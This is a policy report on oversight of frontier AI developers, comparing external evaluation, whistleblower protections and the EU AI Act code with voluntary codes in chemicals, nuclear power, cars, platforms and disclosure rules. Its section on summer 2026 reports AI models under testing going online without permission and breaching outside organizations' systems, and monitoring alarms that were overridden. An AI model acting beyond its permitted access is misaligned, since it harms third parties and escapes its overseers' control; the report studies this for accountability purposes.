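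The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The largest reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Accurate reports changed behavior in Gujarat partly because the regulator read them and had the power to punish plants.

The trial changed several things at once, so it can't establish how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements. Applying the Gujarat system to AI also takes some care, because a technician who repeats a particulate reading has an agreed instrument and a legal limit, while evaluators still disagree about what a dangerous model looks like. The system would probably work best for confirming that a developer ran its tests and reported them accurately, for example by having a second evaluator rerun a random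 sample. It would help less with judging whether they were the right tests.

By that standard, the arrangements of autumn 2026 solve part of the problem. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. It is funded by donations and had raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August, so its funding does not depend on a developer's goodwill. But it needs the developer's models and records to do its work, and a company that dislikes a report can offer less access next time. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff who come into its offices, and it gives security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest as its reasons for screening them. Neither company has announced random assignment of evaluators or repeat checks by a second evaluator.

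### What the summer of 2026 revealed

The summer's incidents offer a rough test of whether published documents and outside evaluators would have warned the public. In July, models that OpenAI was testing got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible (Willison 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI named its own models five days later. It had discovered the connection almost by accident when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some of OpenAI's login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them because of the attack (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

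*5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July. It went through more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found that three of its models had reached the systems of three outside organizations. A misunderstanding with a contractor had left the models connected to the internet. *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed this on 30 July and that two of the three organizations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them. Meta disclosed a similar incident in the following weeks.

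Evaluations had been published for one of the two OpenAI models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's report on it is dated 26 June, and Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a 9 July assessment covering deception, scheming and sabotage. But OpenAI identified the other model, which it used only for internal research, as the main cause. Developers usually publish system cards for the models they release, so even someone who had read everything available in early July would have had little reason to expect what happened.

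Outside evaluators did not find any of these incidents, and most of the evaluators had no chance to. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do more embedded work, but the dates support it, since the trouble at OpenAI began in May during training.

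In late May, an internal OpenAI team noticed agents going online when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty decided that the test could continue. The public learned of both episodes on 26 August, when OpenAI released a technical report, described in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). OpenAI conceded in the report that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

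An embedded assessor with access to the monitoring records might have seen the same warnings and taken them more seriously. The public might still not have found out. Under the terms Transluce accepted in November, an assessor could have reported the problem to the independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but could not have published results about a model used only inside the company.

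Voluntary disclosure had one clear success. OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to look for similar cases, and Anthropic told the public within a week of starting its search. If it had kept quiet, two of the affected organizations might never have known they were affected. Still, a history like this can include only the incidents that somebody found and chose to reveal. If California's complaint is accurate, even OpenAI's later statements covered fewer than half of the incidents it knew about.

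### Employees as a source of information

Some OpenAI employees knew of the warning signs about eight weeks before the company publicly linked its models to the attack. Staff can often spot a false or incomplete statement sooner than any visitor, but they need someone to report it to and some assurance that they won't lose their jobs for doing so.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to run a channel for anonymous internal reports and forbids retaliation against employees who report a serious danger. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company. The law does not list outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who confides in one would need some other source of protection.

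A company can also discourage its staff from speaking after they leave. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox (*ChatGPT Can Talk, but OpenAI Employees Sure Can't*) that departing OpenAI staff risked losing their vested equity if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after the story. By July 2025, it was the only one of the seven companies then graded in the AI Safety Index that had published its full whistleblowing policy.

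On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

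The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly right. A company has to be able to punish leaks of sensitive information, but a researcher who works with an outside evaluator has to share some of it. Judging whether these three went too far would require seeing the messages they sent and the rules that applied at the time. Either way, any former colleague who can't tell what the rules allow has good reason to share much less than they permit.

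OpenAI set a clearer rule five weeks later, at least for Apollo's assessors. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts them, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This matters little to an employee with an innocuous question, but one who believes that a published test result is false would have to let the company know before discussing it with the assessors.

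## How did voluntary codes and public disclosure work in other industries?

Frontier AI codes date only from 2023, and too few developers remain outside them for a good comparison. Older industries have longer records and, in a few cases, a proper comparison group. Nuclear power has the best record of the six cases below, and an insurer and a regulator backed its scheme. American chemical companies that adopted a code polluted at least as much as similar companies outside it, though they may have had fewer accidents. European carmakers missed a voluntary target and later met a legal one, at least in laboratory tests. Signatories of the EU's disinformation code never agreed on a measure of success. Two American disclosure rules changed what companies reported or how they scored in inspections, but researchers disagree about how much the public benefited.

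### Chemicals: a code without expulsions

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favorable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% in 1980. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites industry polls showing that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. A careful company could therefore do little to protect its own reputation. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a program called Responsible Care and required all members to take part.

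The program had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes covered procedures and left results to the companies. Members had to achieve an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", for example, but each chose how much to reduce and how. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment, which no outsider had to verify. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the program, but by 2000 it had never done so.

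King and Lenox could test the program because federal law already required chemical plants to report their toxic emissions. They used reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990, and 160 were in 1996, which left many non-members for comparison.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what each plant would normally emit in a given year for its size and branch of the industry, since large plants emit more than small ones. Each plant's score was the difference between its actual emissions and that estimate. Each company's score was the average across its plants, so it improved only if the company's performance improved relative to its peers.

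Members were dirtier than their peers when the program began, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction and still have improved less than companies outside the program.

The companies that joined may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their emissions. King and Lenox therefore ran a second test, which compared each company before and after it joined or left. The difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, but few companies changed status in those years, so this test was unlikely to detect an effect in either direction. Together, the two tests give no sign that the program reduced pollution and only weak evidence that it increased it.

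Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this problem more directly. They looked for pressures that would push a company into the program without directly affecting the plant they were studying. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, uses Dow Chemical as an example. Local pressure over a plant in New Jersey gives Dow more reason to join, and joining enrolls its Louisiana plant too. But that pressure gives Dow no direct reason to change its emissions in Louisiana. If emissions there differ from those at similar plants outside the program, the program is a more likely explanation. The method would fail if Dow copied cleaner technology from one plant to the other, and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks for such problems.

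"Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution? Responsible Care in the Chemical Industry" studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. It found that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Pollution across the whole sample fell by about 4% a year, so the increase offset three to four years of that decline. An earlier draft of the paper found a smaller increase, and only in some versions of the test, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

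The same economists found a much better result for accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), their main estimate is that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. When they instead matched members with similar-looking non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents, which still implied savings of $180 million a year.

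The contrast between accidents and pollution makes sense if the code mainly helped companies do what was already in their financial interest. An explosion damages the company's own plant, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. An AI code may likewise do more to prevent failures that annoy customers than to make companies delay a profitable release.

The association announced in 2002 that independent auditors would have to certify every member, and the requirement took effect in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) estimated the effect of certification by comparing the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at non-member plants over the same years. Across 821 plants, it found no statistically significant effect. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, which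 used a similar method on 1,460 plants, found no significant effect on accidents either.

One likely reason is that the auditors assessed procedures rather than emissions. An earlier draft, *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), explains that they certified a company's system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, so a company with good procedures could pass despite high emissions. Timing may also have mattered, because government rules covered 75% of the program's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, which left less for a voluntary program to add.

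Vidovic and colleagues note that the two most systematic studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management systems, found that certified facilities cut pollution more than uncertified ones. But the chemical industry's experience is a warning for the White House accord, whose auditors would also assess a developer's controls rather than the safety of its models.

The American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, announced another record for employee safety in *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026). Its *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017 and nearly 1,200 audited facilities. Figures for members alone aren't enough to determine what the program contributed, because non-members may have improved faster,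 as they did in the 1990s.

Researchers could discover this only because hundreds of similar companies stayed outside the program and the law required both members and non-members to report the same chemicals. Frontier AI has a handful of developers and no common unit for measuring harm, so a code that failed in the same way could appear successful for years.

### Nuclear power: inspectors, an insurer and a regulator

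After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to stricter government rules. That December the companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). As the title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) suggests, each company's future depended on how the others ran their plants, because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public and the government against all of them.

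The fullest description of INPO's methods comes from the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), which considered whether the oil industry should copy them. INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing and reviewing the report. A third of the team worked for INPO permanently, and the rest were on loan from the industry. Visiting peers could not inspect their own company, but would know from experience what a well-run plant looked like.

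The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each nuclear site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 companies in a private room and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A plant with a 5 had to shut down, though no site had received that grade since the late 1980s. Plants with a 1 were publicly congratulated at dinner.

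Besides sparing companies embarrassment, good grades lowered their insurance premiums. The mutual insurer that covered damage to their plants also required them to belong to INPO or arrange equivalent oversight. The oil spill commission found that no company had ever chosen the alternative, and that a company that left INPO would probably face a quick discussion about canceling its insurance. Membership was voluntary, but leaving could have made it very difficult to run a nuclear plant.

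A federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), could also intervene. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. Its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not satisfy INPO, which sent more inspectors and letters. INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's plan for reopening, and in 1988 several of its top executives lost their jobs. Even under favorable conditions, the scheme took more than three years to remove managers whose failings its inspectors had already reported.

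Performance improved a great deal. The oil spill commission reports far fewer emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in the rate of collective radiation accidents compared with the 1980s. According to the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), the median plant now produces more than 93% of its potential output, and radiation doses and workplace accidents are near record lows. INPO wrote that part of the report, but it acknowledged an increase in emergency shutdowns in late 2023 and early 2024.

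It is harder to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members for comparison. Government rules also became stricter over the same decades, and the companies gained experience. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, has complained that some INPO inspections lacked rigor and has asked whether an institute funded by the companies can be impartial.

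Self-regulation in the nuclear industry succeeded through inspection rather than public disclosure. INPO shares a plant's grade and report with the company and the insurer, and tells the NRC about serious problems, but doesn't publish any of this. It argues that staff speak frankly only when they trust that outsiders won't use what they say against them. This secrecy is less dangerous than it would be for AI, because INPO's policy is to ensure that the NRC learns of any failure to comply with federal rules, and the White House accord has no similar safeguard.

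Competition also makes the nuclear industry a weaker comparison for AI. King and Lenox note that regulation had reduced competition between nuclear companies, so one could lend its best engineers to another with little harm to its own business. OpenAI would be much less willing to let Google's engineers spend two weeks examining its unreleased models. The oil spill commission expected a similar problem in offshore drilling, where companies guard their technology and worry that cooperation could break antitrust law.

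### Cars: a missed target and then a law

In 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association promised the European Commission that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometer by 2008, about 25% less than in 1995. Japanese and Korean manufacturers made similar promises for 2009. An official laboratory test measured each model's emissions, so the public could follow progress from year to year. Manufacturers faced no fine for missing their targets, but the Commission said it would consider legislation if they did.

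The target applied to the association as a whole, not to each manufacturer. Suppose two companies each sell half the cars and jointly promise an average of 140 grams. One spends heavily on new technology and gets down to 140, while the other stops at 170. The average is 155, so the association has broken its promise, but neither company has broken one of its own. The company that reached 140 still shares the blame.

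The industry met an interim goal for 2003 and then fell behind. New cars sold in the EU averaged about 186 grams of CO2 per kilometre in 1995 and about 154 in 2008, so manufacturers delivered roughly 70% of the promised cut. By February 2007 the Commission had concluded that they would miss the target and announced that it would propose a law. The EU adopted that law, Regulation 443/2009, in April 2009.

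The regulation set an average of 130 grams, to apply fully from 2015, and gave each manufacturer its own target, adjusted for the weight of its cars. Manufacturers that exceeded their targets owed a penalty for every car they sold. Before 2019, this was €5 for the first excess gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for the fourth. A company that sold a million cars and exceeded its target by four grams therefore owed €140 million. From 2019, every excess gram cost €95, so the same company would owe €380 million. The average for new cars fell below 130 grams in 2013, two years early, and was about 120 in 2015.

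Some of this progress appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group that helped uncover Volkswagen's cheating on diesel tests, compared official figures with drivers' real fuel use. *From Laboratory to Road* (2016) estimated that real emissions exceeded the official figure by about 9% for cars sold in 2001 and by 42% for those sold in 2015. The official average fell by 29% between those years, from about 170 grams to 120. Adjusted for the gap, it fell by only 8%, from about 185 grams to 170. The gap was already widening before the law, but it widened faster afterwards. Penalties made manufacturers improve the number that regulators measured, and AI developers facing fines over test results would have the same incentive.

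Even so, the promise left Europe better placed to legislate. By the time it failed, everyone had agreed on a test and had a decade of data, and the EU went from announcing a regulation to adopting it in only about two years. But eleven years passed between the promise and the law. Carbon dioxide does its damage gradually, so later cuts can limit the harm from a slow start, which would not be possible after a severe accident with an AI model.

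### Online platforms: a code that companies could leave

Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in autumn 2018, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later. The code's commitments included labelling political advertising, closing fake accounts and helping researchers, and each signatory chose the ones that suited its services. The only sanction was that the European Commission might propose a law.

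Before the launch, an advisory group of media organizations, academics and campaigners complained that the code had no measurable objectives and no means of enforcement. The companies' reports soon illustrated the problem. Facebook reported disabling about 2.2 billion fake accounts in the first three months of 2019. Readers couldn't tell whether this was good news, because they didn't know how many fake accounts Facebook had missed or how quickly people were creating new ones. In its own assessment in September 2020, the Commission criticized the lack of common definitions and indicators.

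A stronger version followed in June 2022, with 44 commitments, 128 detailed measures and 34 signatories. But companies could still choose which commitments to sign, and could leave at any time. Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought the previous October, withdrew in May 2023. That September, the research company TrustLab published a pilot study of six platforms in Poland, Slovakia and Spain, and reported that disinformation was easiest to find on Twitter. One pilot can't prove much, but the result is consistent with the concern that companies with the most to fix will leave voluntary schemes.

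By then the EU had passed the Digital Services Act, which makes the largest platforms assess and reduce risks such as disinformation whether or not they sign a code. The act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. On 1 July 2025 the code became a code of conduct under the act. Signing remained voluntary, but a large platform that signed now had to pay an independent auditor to check each year whether it kept its commitments.

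As this deadline approached, companies promised less. Google withdrew from its commitments on fact-checking. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin nonprofit, found that the largest platforms accepted 31% fewer measures than in 2022. A generous reading is that the companies had become more honest and dropped promises they didn't intend to keep. Still, anyone who plans to add penalties to an AI code later should expect some signatories to reduce their commitments just before the penalties take effect.

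The law gave the Commission a way to act against a company that had left the code. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million under the act for a misleading verification badge, a poor public archive of advertisements and obstacles for researchers who wanted data. The first version of the code had already included promises about advertising transparency and access for researchers.

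Most disinformation is legal speech, so European governments had good reason not to define it precisely and punish companies for hosting it. Penalizing a company for skipping a safety test would not restrict legal speech, so an AI code could be much more exact about what counts as a breach.

### Toxic emissions: was the reported fall real?

Bhopal also led to a disclosure law. In 1986 Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, the source of the emissions data in the studies of Responsible Care. In the years that King and Lenox studied, a plant had to report if it had at least ten full-time employees and made or processed 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or used more than 10,000 pounds. A company could be fined up to $25,000 a day for failing to report, but the law added no limits on emissions to those in the company's other permits.

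The first reports surprised investors. James Hamilton, in *Pollution as News* (1995), found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures came out. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen, in *Information as Regulation* (1997), found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999, and many people came to see the inventory as proof that publicity alone could reduce pollution.

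However, the companies supplied the figures themselves, and the law let them estimate emissions instead of measuring them. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors. Large reported reductions did not always match the concentrations in the air. They also checked the first digits of the reported numbers. In many natural sets of figures, 1 is the most common first digit and 9 the least common, and invented or carelessly rounded numbers often break this pattern. The figures for lead and nitric acid did not fit the pattern, which suggests that some plants were reporting inaccurately.

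Some of the decline also came from the reporting rules. A plant that cut its use of a chemical from 10,100 pounds to 9,900 could stop reporting, and its entire release then dropped out of the totals. Lori Bennear estimated in *What Do We Really Know?* (2008) that this could account for up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. Plants also had to report how their output had changed, so that readers could tell whether a plant had become cleaner or was just producing less. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger concluded that this number was close to useless, because a plant whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

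At least some of the reported decline may have been real, since the stock market studies suggest that some companies responded to the publicity, and 40% is an upper estimate for one state. But the true decline was probably smaller than the reported one. Researchers know this largely because they could check the reports against measurements of the air around factories, which anyone with a monitor can take. Outsiders have no equivalent way to check what a developer reports about a model it uses only inside the company.

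### Restaurant grades: a famous result that did not hold up

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade near the entrance. County inspectors scored each kitchen out of 100, and 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. These were nearly ideal conditions for disclosure to change behavior, because an inspector determined the grade and customers saw it as they were deciding where to eat. The main penalty was losing customers, but the county could also close a dangerous kitchen.

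In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that inspection scores rose and customers became more sensitive to differences in hygiene after Los Angeles introduced restaurant hygiene grades. They also compared hospital admissions for food-related illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and attributed a 20% fall to the grades. Scholars and officials cited this result for years as evidence that a simple disclosure rule could protect public health.

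Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reexamined restaurant hygiene grading with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began. An outbreak like that can make grading look effective when it isn't. If a county normally has 100 hospital admissions a year and an outbreak raises the number to 125, the return to 100 is a 20% drop, even if kitchens are no cleaner.

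Ho and colleagues tested this explanation by applying the original method to other counties in Southern California, where restaurant grading had not changed, and found the same apparent benefit. The fall in illness therefore can't be credited to the grades. The rise in inspection scores could reflect either cleaner kitchens or inspectors' reluctance to give an 89, one point short of an A.

The restaurant grades may have had a modest effect that the reanalysis could not detect in hospital data. But their benefit to health was still unproven two decades later, even though they were mandatory, assigned by official inspectors and easy for anyone to understand. AI system cards are harder to read, developers assess their own models, and readers can't avoid a risky model as easily as diners can avoid a dirty restaurant.

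### Which conditions went with success?

Measurable outcomes helped in every case, though they did not guarantee success. Carmakers missed their precise target, but no one could deny that they had missed it, and legislators had a number they could put in a law. By contrast, the disinformation code's signatories and critics could argue indefinitely about whether it was working. Car emissions tests and the Toxics Release Inventory also show that a measure becomes less reliable when companies have a reason to improve the figure without improving what it represents.

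Outside inspection had very different results in the nuclear and chemical industries. INPO's teams watched operators at work and graded the plant's performance, and a bad grade raised the owner's insurance costs. The chemical industry's auditors certified only that a management system existed. For inspection to work, it seems that inspectors need access to the operations that could go wrong, and someone with power over the company has to act on the findings.

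The power to exclude a member matters only if companies need to be members. Nuclear operators needed INPO membership to keep their insurance on ordinary terms. Twitter could leave the disinformation code and operate as before, and the chemical association never used its power to exclude members. The oil spill commission cites a more favorable view of Responsible Care, in which executives of leading companies pressed laggards at industry meetings. That may have helped prevent accidents, but the studies of pollution show no sign that it reduced emissions.

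When one chemical or nuclear company had a disaster, the others in its industry suffered losses too. King and Lenox suggest why this was not enough for the chemical industry. Its companies shared a reputation, which a trade association can repair with better public relations as well as with cleaner plants. Frontier developers are in a similar position, which is a reason to be wary of an AI code that mainly improves the industry's image.

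A credible threat of law may be the most important of the five conditions. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King observes that effective programs rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. The oil spill commission describes how a program can fail without that threat. American power companies adopted a voluntary plan for managing toxic coal ash, and the federal environmental regulator held back from writing rules. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began a voluntary program in 2004 that let the largest investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended the program four years later, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

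Six cases can't establish which of these conditions is essential, especially as the clearest success had all five at once.

| Case | Result | Measurable outcomes? | Outside inspection? | Power to exclude? | Shared losses? | Credible threat of law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | No sign of less pollution; probably fewer accidents | Yes, but the code set no targets | None required until 2005, and then of management systems | On paper; unused as of 2000 | Yes, mainly reputation | Partly; government rules gradually overtook the code |
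| INPO | Large safety gains, with no comparison group | Yes | Yes, by INPO and the NRC | Yes; insurance depended on membership or equivalent oversight | Yes, very strong | Yes; the NRC could shut a plant |
| European carmakers' promise | About 70% of the promised cut | Yes, though the test flattered the cars | Official test, but no individual targets | No effective power | Weak | Uncertain until 2007 |
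| EU disinformation code | Unclear | No agreed measure | None until audits under the Digital Services Act | No; companies could leave freely | Weak | Weak in 2018, strong by 2023 |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Reported releases fell by almost half; the real fall was probably smaller | Yes, but companies estimated their own figures | Limited | Not applicable; reporting was compulsory | Weak; each company had its own figures | Already law, for reporting only |
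| Los Angeles hygiene grades | Higher scores; benefit to health unproven | Yes | Yes, by county inspectors | The county could close a restaurant | Weak; each restaurant had its own grade | Already law |

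## How does the European Union put penalties behind a voluntary code?

The European Union attaches its penalties to a law, the AI Act, and uses a voluntary code to spell out how developers can obey it. Developers that refuse to sign the code still have the same legal duties. To fine a company, the European Commission has to show that the company broke the Act, and a broken commitment under the code is only evidence of that, not an offense in itself. The Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August 2026. By early December it had questioned more than 30 companies and fined none.

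### From the Act to the code

Article 53 of the Act applies to every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market. The company must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*, the usual dividing line is 10^25 computing operations in training, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the models against cyberattack.

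The Act doesn't specify which tests to run or how much remaining risk is too much. Article 56 leaves such details to codes of practice, which the Commission's AI Office helps to organize. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting developers, academics and campaigners. The Commission published it in July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline.

Under Article 56, the Commission could also write common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by 2 August 2025. Companies therefore knew that rejecting every draft could leave them with binding rules. The American companies that negotiated the White House commitments did not face this pressure.

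### Does signing create a presumption of conformity?

The AI Act lets developers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonized standard is available. European standards bodies write these technical specifications at the Commission's request. Under Article 55, following a harmonized standard creates a "presumption of conformity", but only for the duties the standard covers. The Commission must then assume that the developer is obeying the law on those duties until it can show otherwise. Signing the code doesn't create this presumption, though commentators often claim it does. A developer that follows neither an approved code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

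The distinction would matter if, for example, a signatory ran every test the code calls for but the AI Office thought its analysis of the results was poor. With a presumption, the Office would first have to overcome the assumption that the company had complied. Without one, the company can point to an accepted method, but the Office can still find the work inadequate.

The Commission and the board of member states judged the code adequate in August 2025. The Act, as passed in 2024, also let the Commission formally approve a code and give it "general validity" across the Union, but that clause doesn't mention a presumption either.

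Companies are not punished for declining to sign, but signing has some practical advantages. The Commission promised signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, adds that signatories can expect more trust, while non-signatories can expect more requests for information and have to answer them in more detail. The Act also requires the Commission to take commitments made under a code into account when it sets a fine.

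### What the safety chapter requires

The code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters cover the duties of every developer of general-purpose AI models (European Commission, 2025). The Safety and Security chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk, and most of its requirements fall under four headings.

In its safety framework, a signatory must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It must also state in the framework who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles, which are overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its owners, and providing assurance that the arrangement works. Signatories must give the people in these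 roles enough staff, money, information and computing power. The White House accord of September 2026 has a similar division of labor, but its signatories don't have to show it to a regulator.

The **model report** applies the framework to a particular model. It describes the model, its test results and its safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable. The developer must send the report to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the developer is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report. The hypothetical developer in the earlier example published its system card three weeks after release. If its model report had been equally late, the developer could still have complied with the code, but only barely, and only if it had asked for the extension and sent an interim report.

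Independent outsiders must also evaluate the model, unless it is similar in safety to one the company has already assessed or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is reasonable while there are so few evaluators, but it gives companies a reason not to search hard. The company also picks the evaluators itself, so the code does not solve the conflict of interest that the Gujarat trial addressed with random assignment.

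Incident reports have the firmest deadlines. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the developer learns of its model's involvement, so poor monitoring can postpone the deadline.

| Document | When is it due? | What does the AI Office get? | What does the public get? |
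|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of training data (Article 53) | On release | The published summary | The same summary |
| Safety framework | Within five business days of the company's adopting it | The full text | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Model report | By release, with a possible extension | The full report, with updates | A summary, on the same condition |
| Serious incident report | Two to fifteen days after the company becomes aware | The report and later updates | Nothing required |

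Companies disclose most of this information to a regulator. They can remove commercially sensitive material from their public summaries, and the Act obliges the Commission to keep trade secrets confidential. This makes it easier for developers to be candid, since they can tell the AI Office about a weakness without telling attackers or competitors. But customers, researchers and journalists can't judge whether the Office is asking good questions. Someone who wants to know what a model can do may learn more from the system card that California requires than from anything companies publish under the European code.

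### Who signed, and who refused

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the roughly two dozen companies that signed the code in the summer of 2025. Many of the others were small firms with no model near the threshold for systemic risk, so the code added fewer frontier developers than it has signatories.

Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond what the Act required. The second complaint has some basis, because the code is far more detailed than Article 55. But someone has to work out the details of a law that requires companies to "assess and mitigate" risk, and a company that doesn't sign has to supply its own and persuade the Commission that they are good enough. In May 2026 Christoph still described Meta as the most prominent company that had not signed.

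xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It supported that part but called the copyright provisions an overreach and said that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation. It must therefore show in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. The choice was unusual because companies that resist AI regulation tend to object to the safety rules first.

A signature alone shows little about how a company handles safety. Mistral and xAI both signed the safety chapter, and both failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index in July 2026. Under the code, however, a company's best evidence of its safety work may be in a report that only the AI Office has read.

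### A year of duties without fines

Articles 53 and 55 took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. In the meantime, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, companies had to notify the AI Office when they knew they were developing one of the most advanced models, and the Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about how they assessed and reduced risks. The Commission also said it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, remembers supervision in this period as very cooperative.

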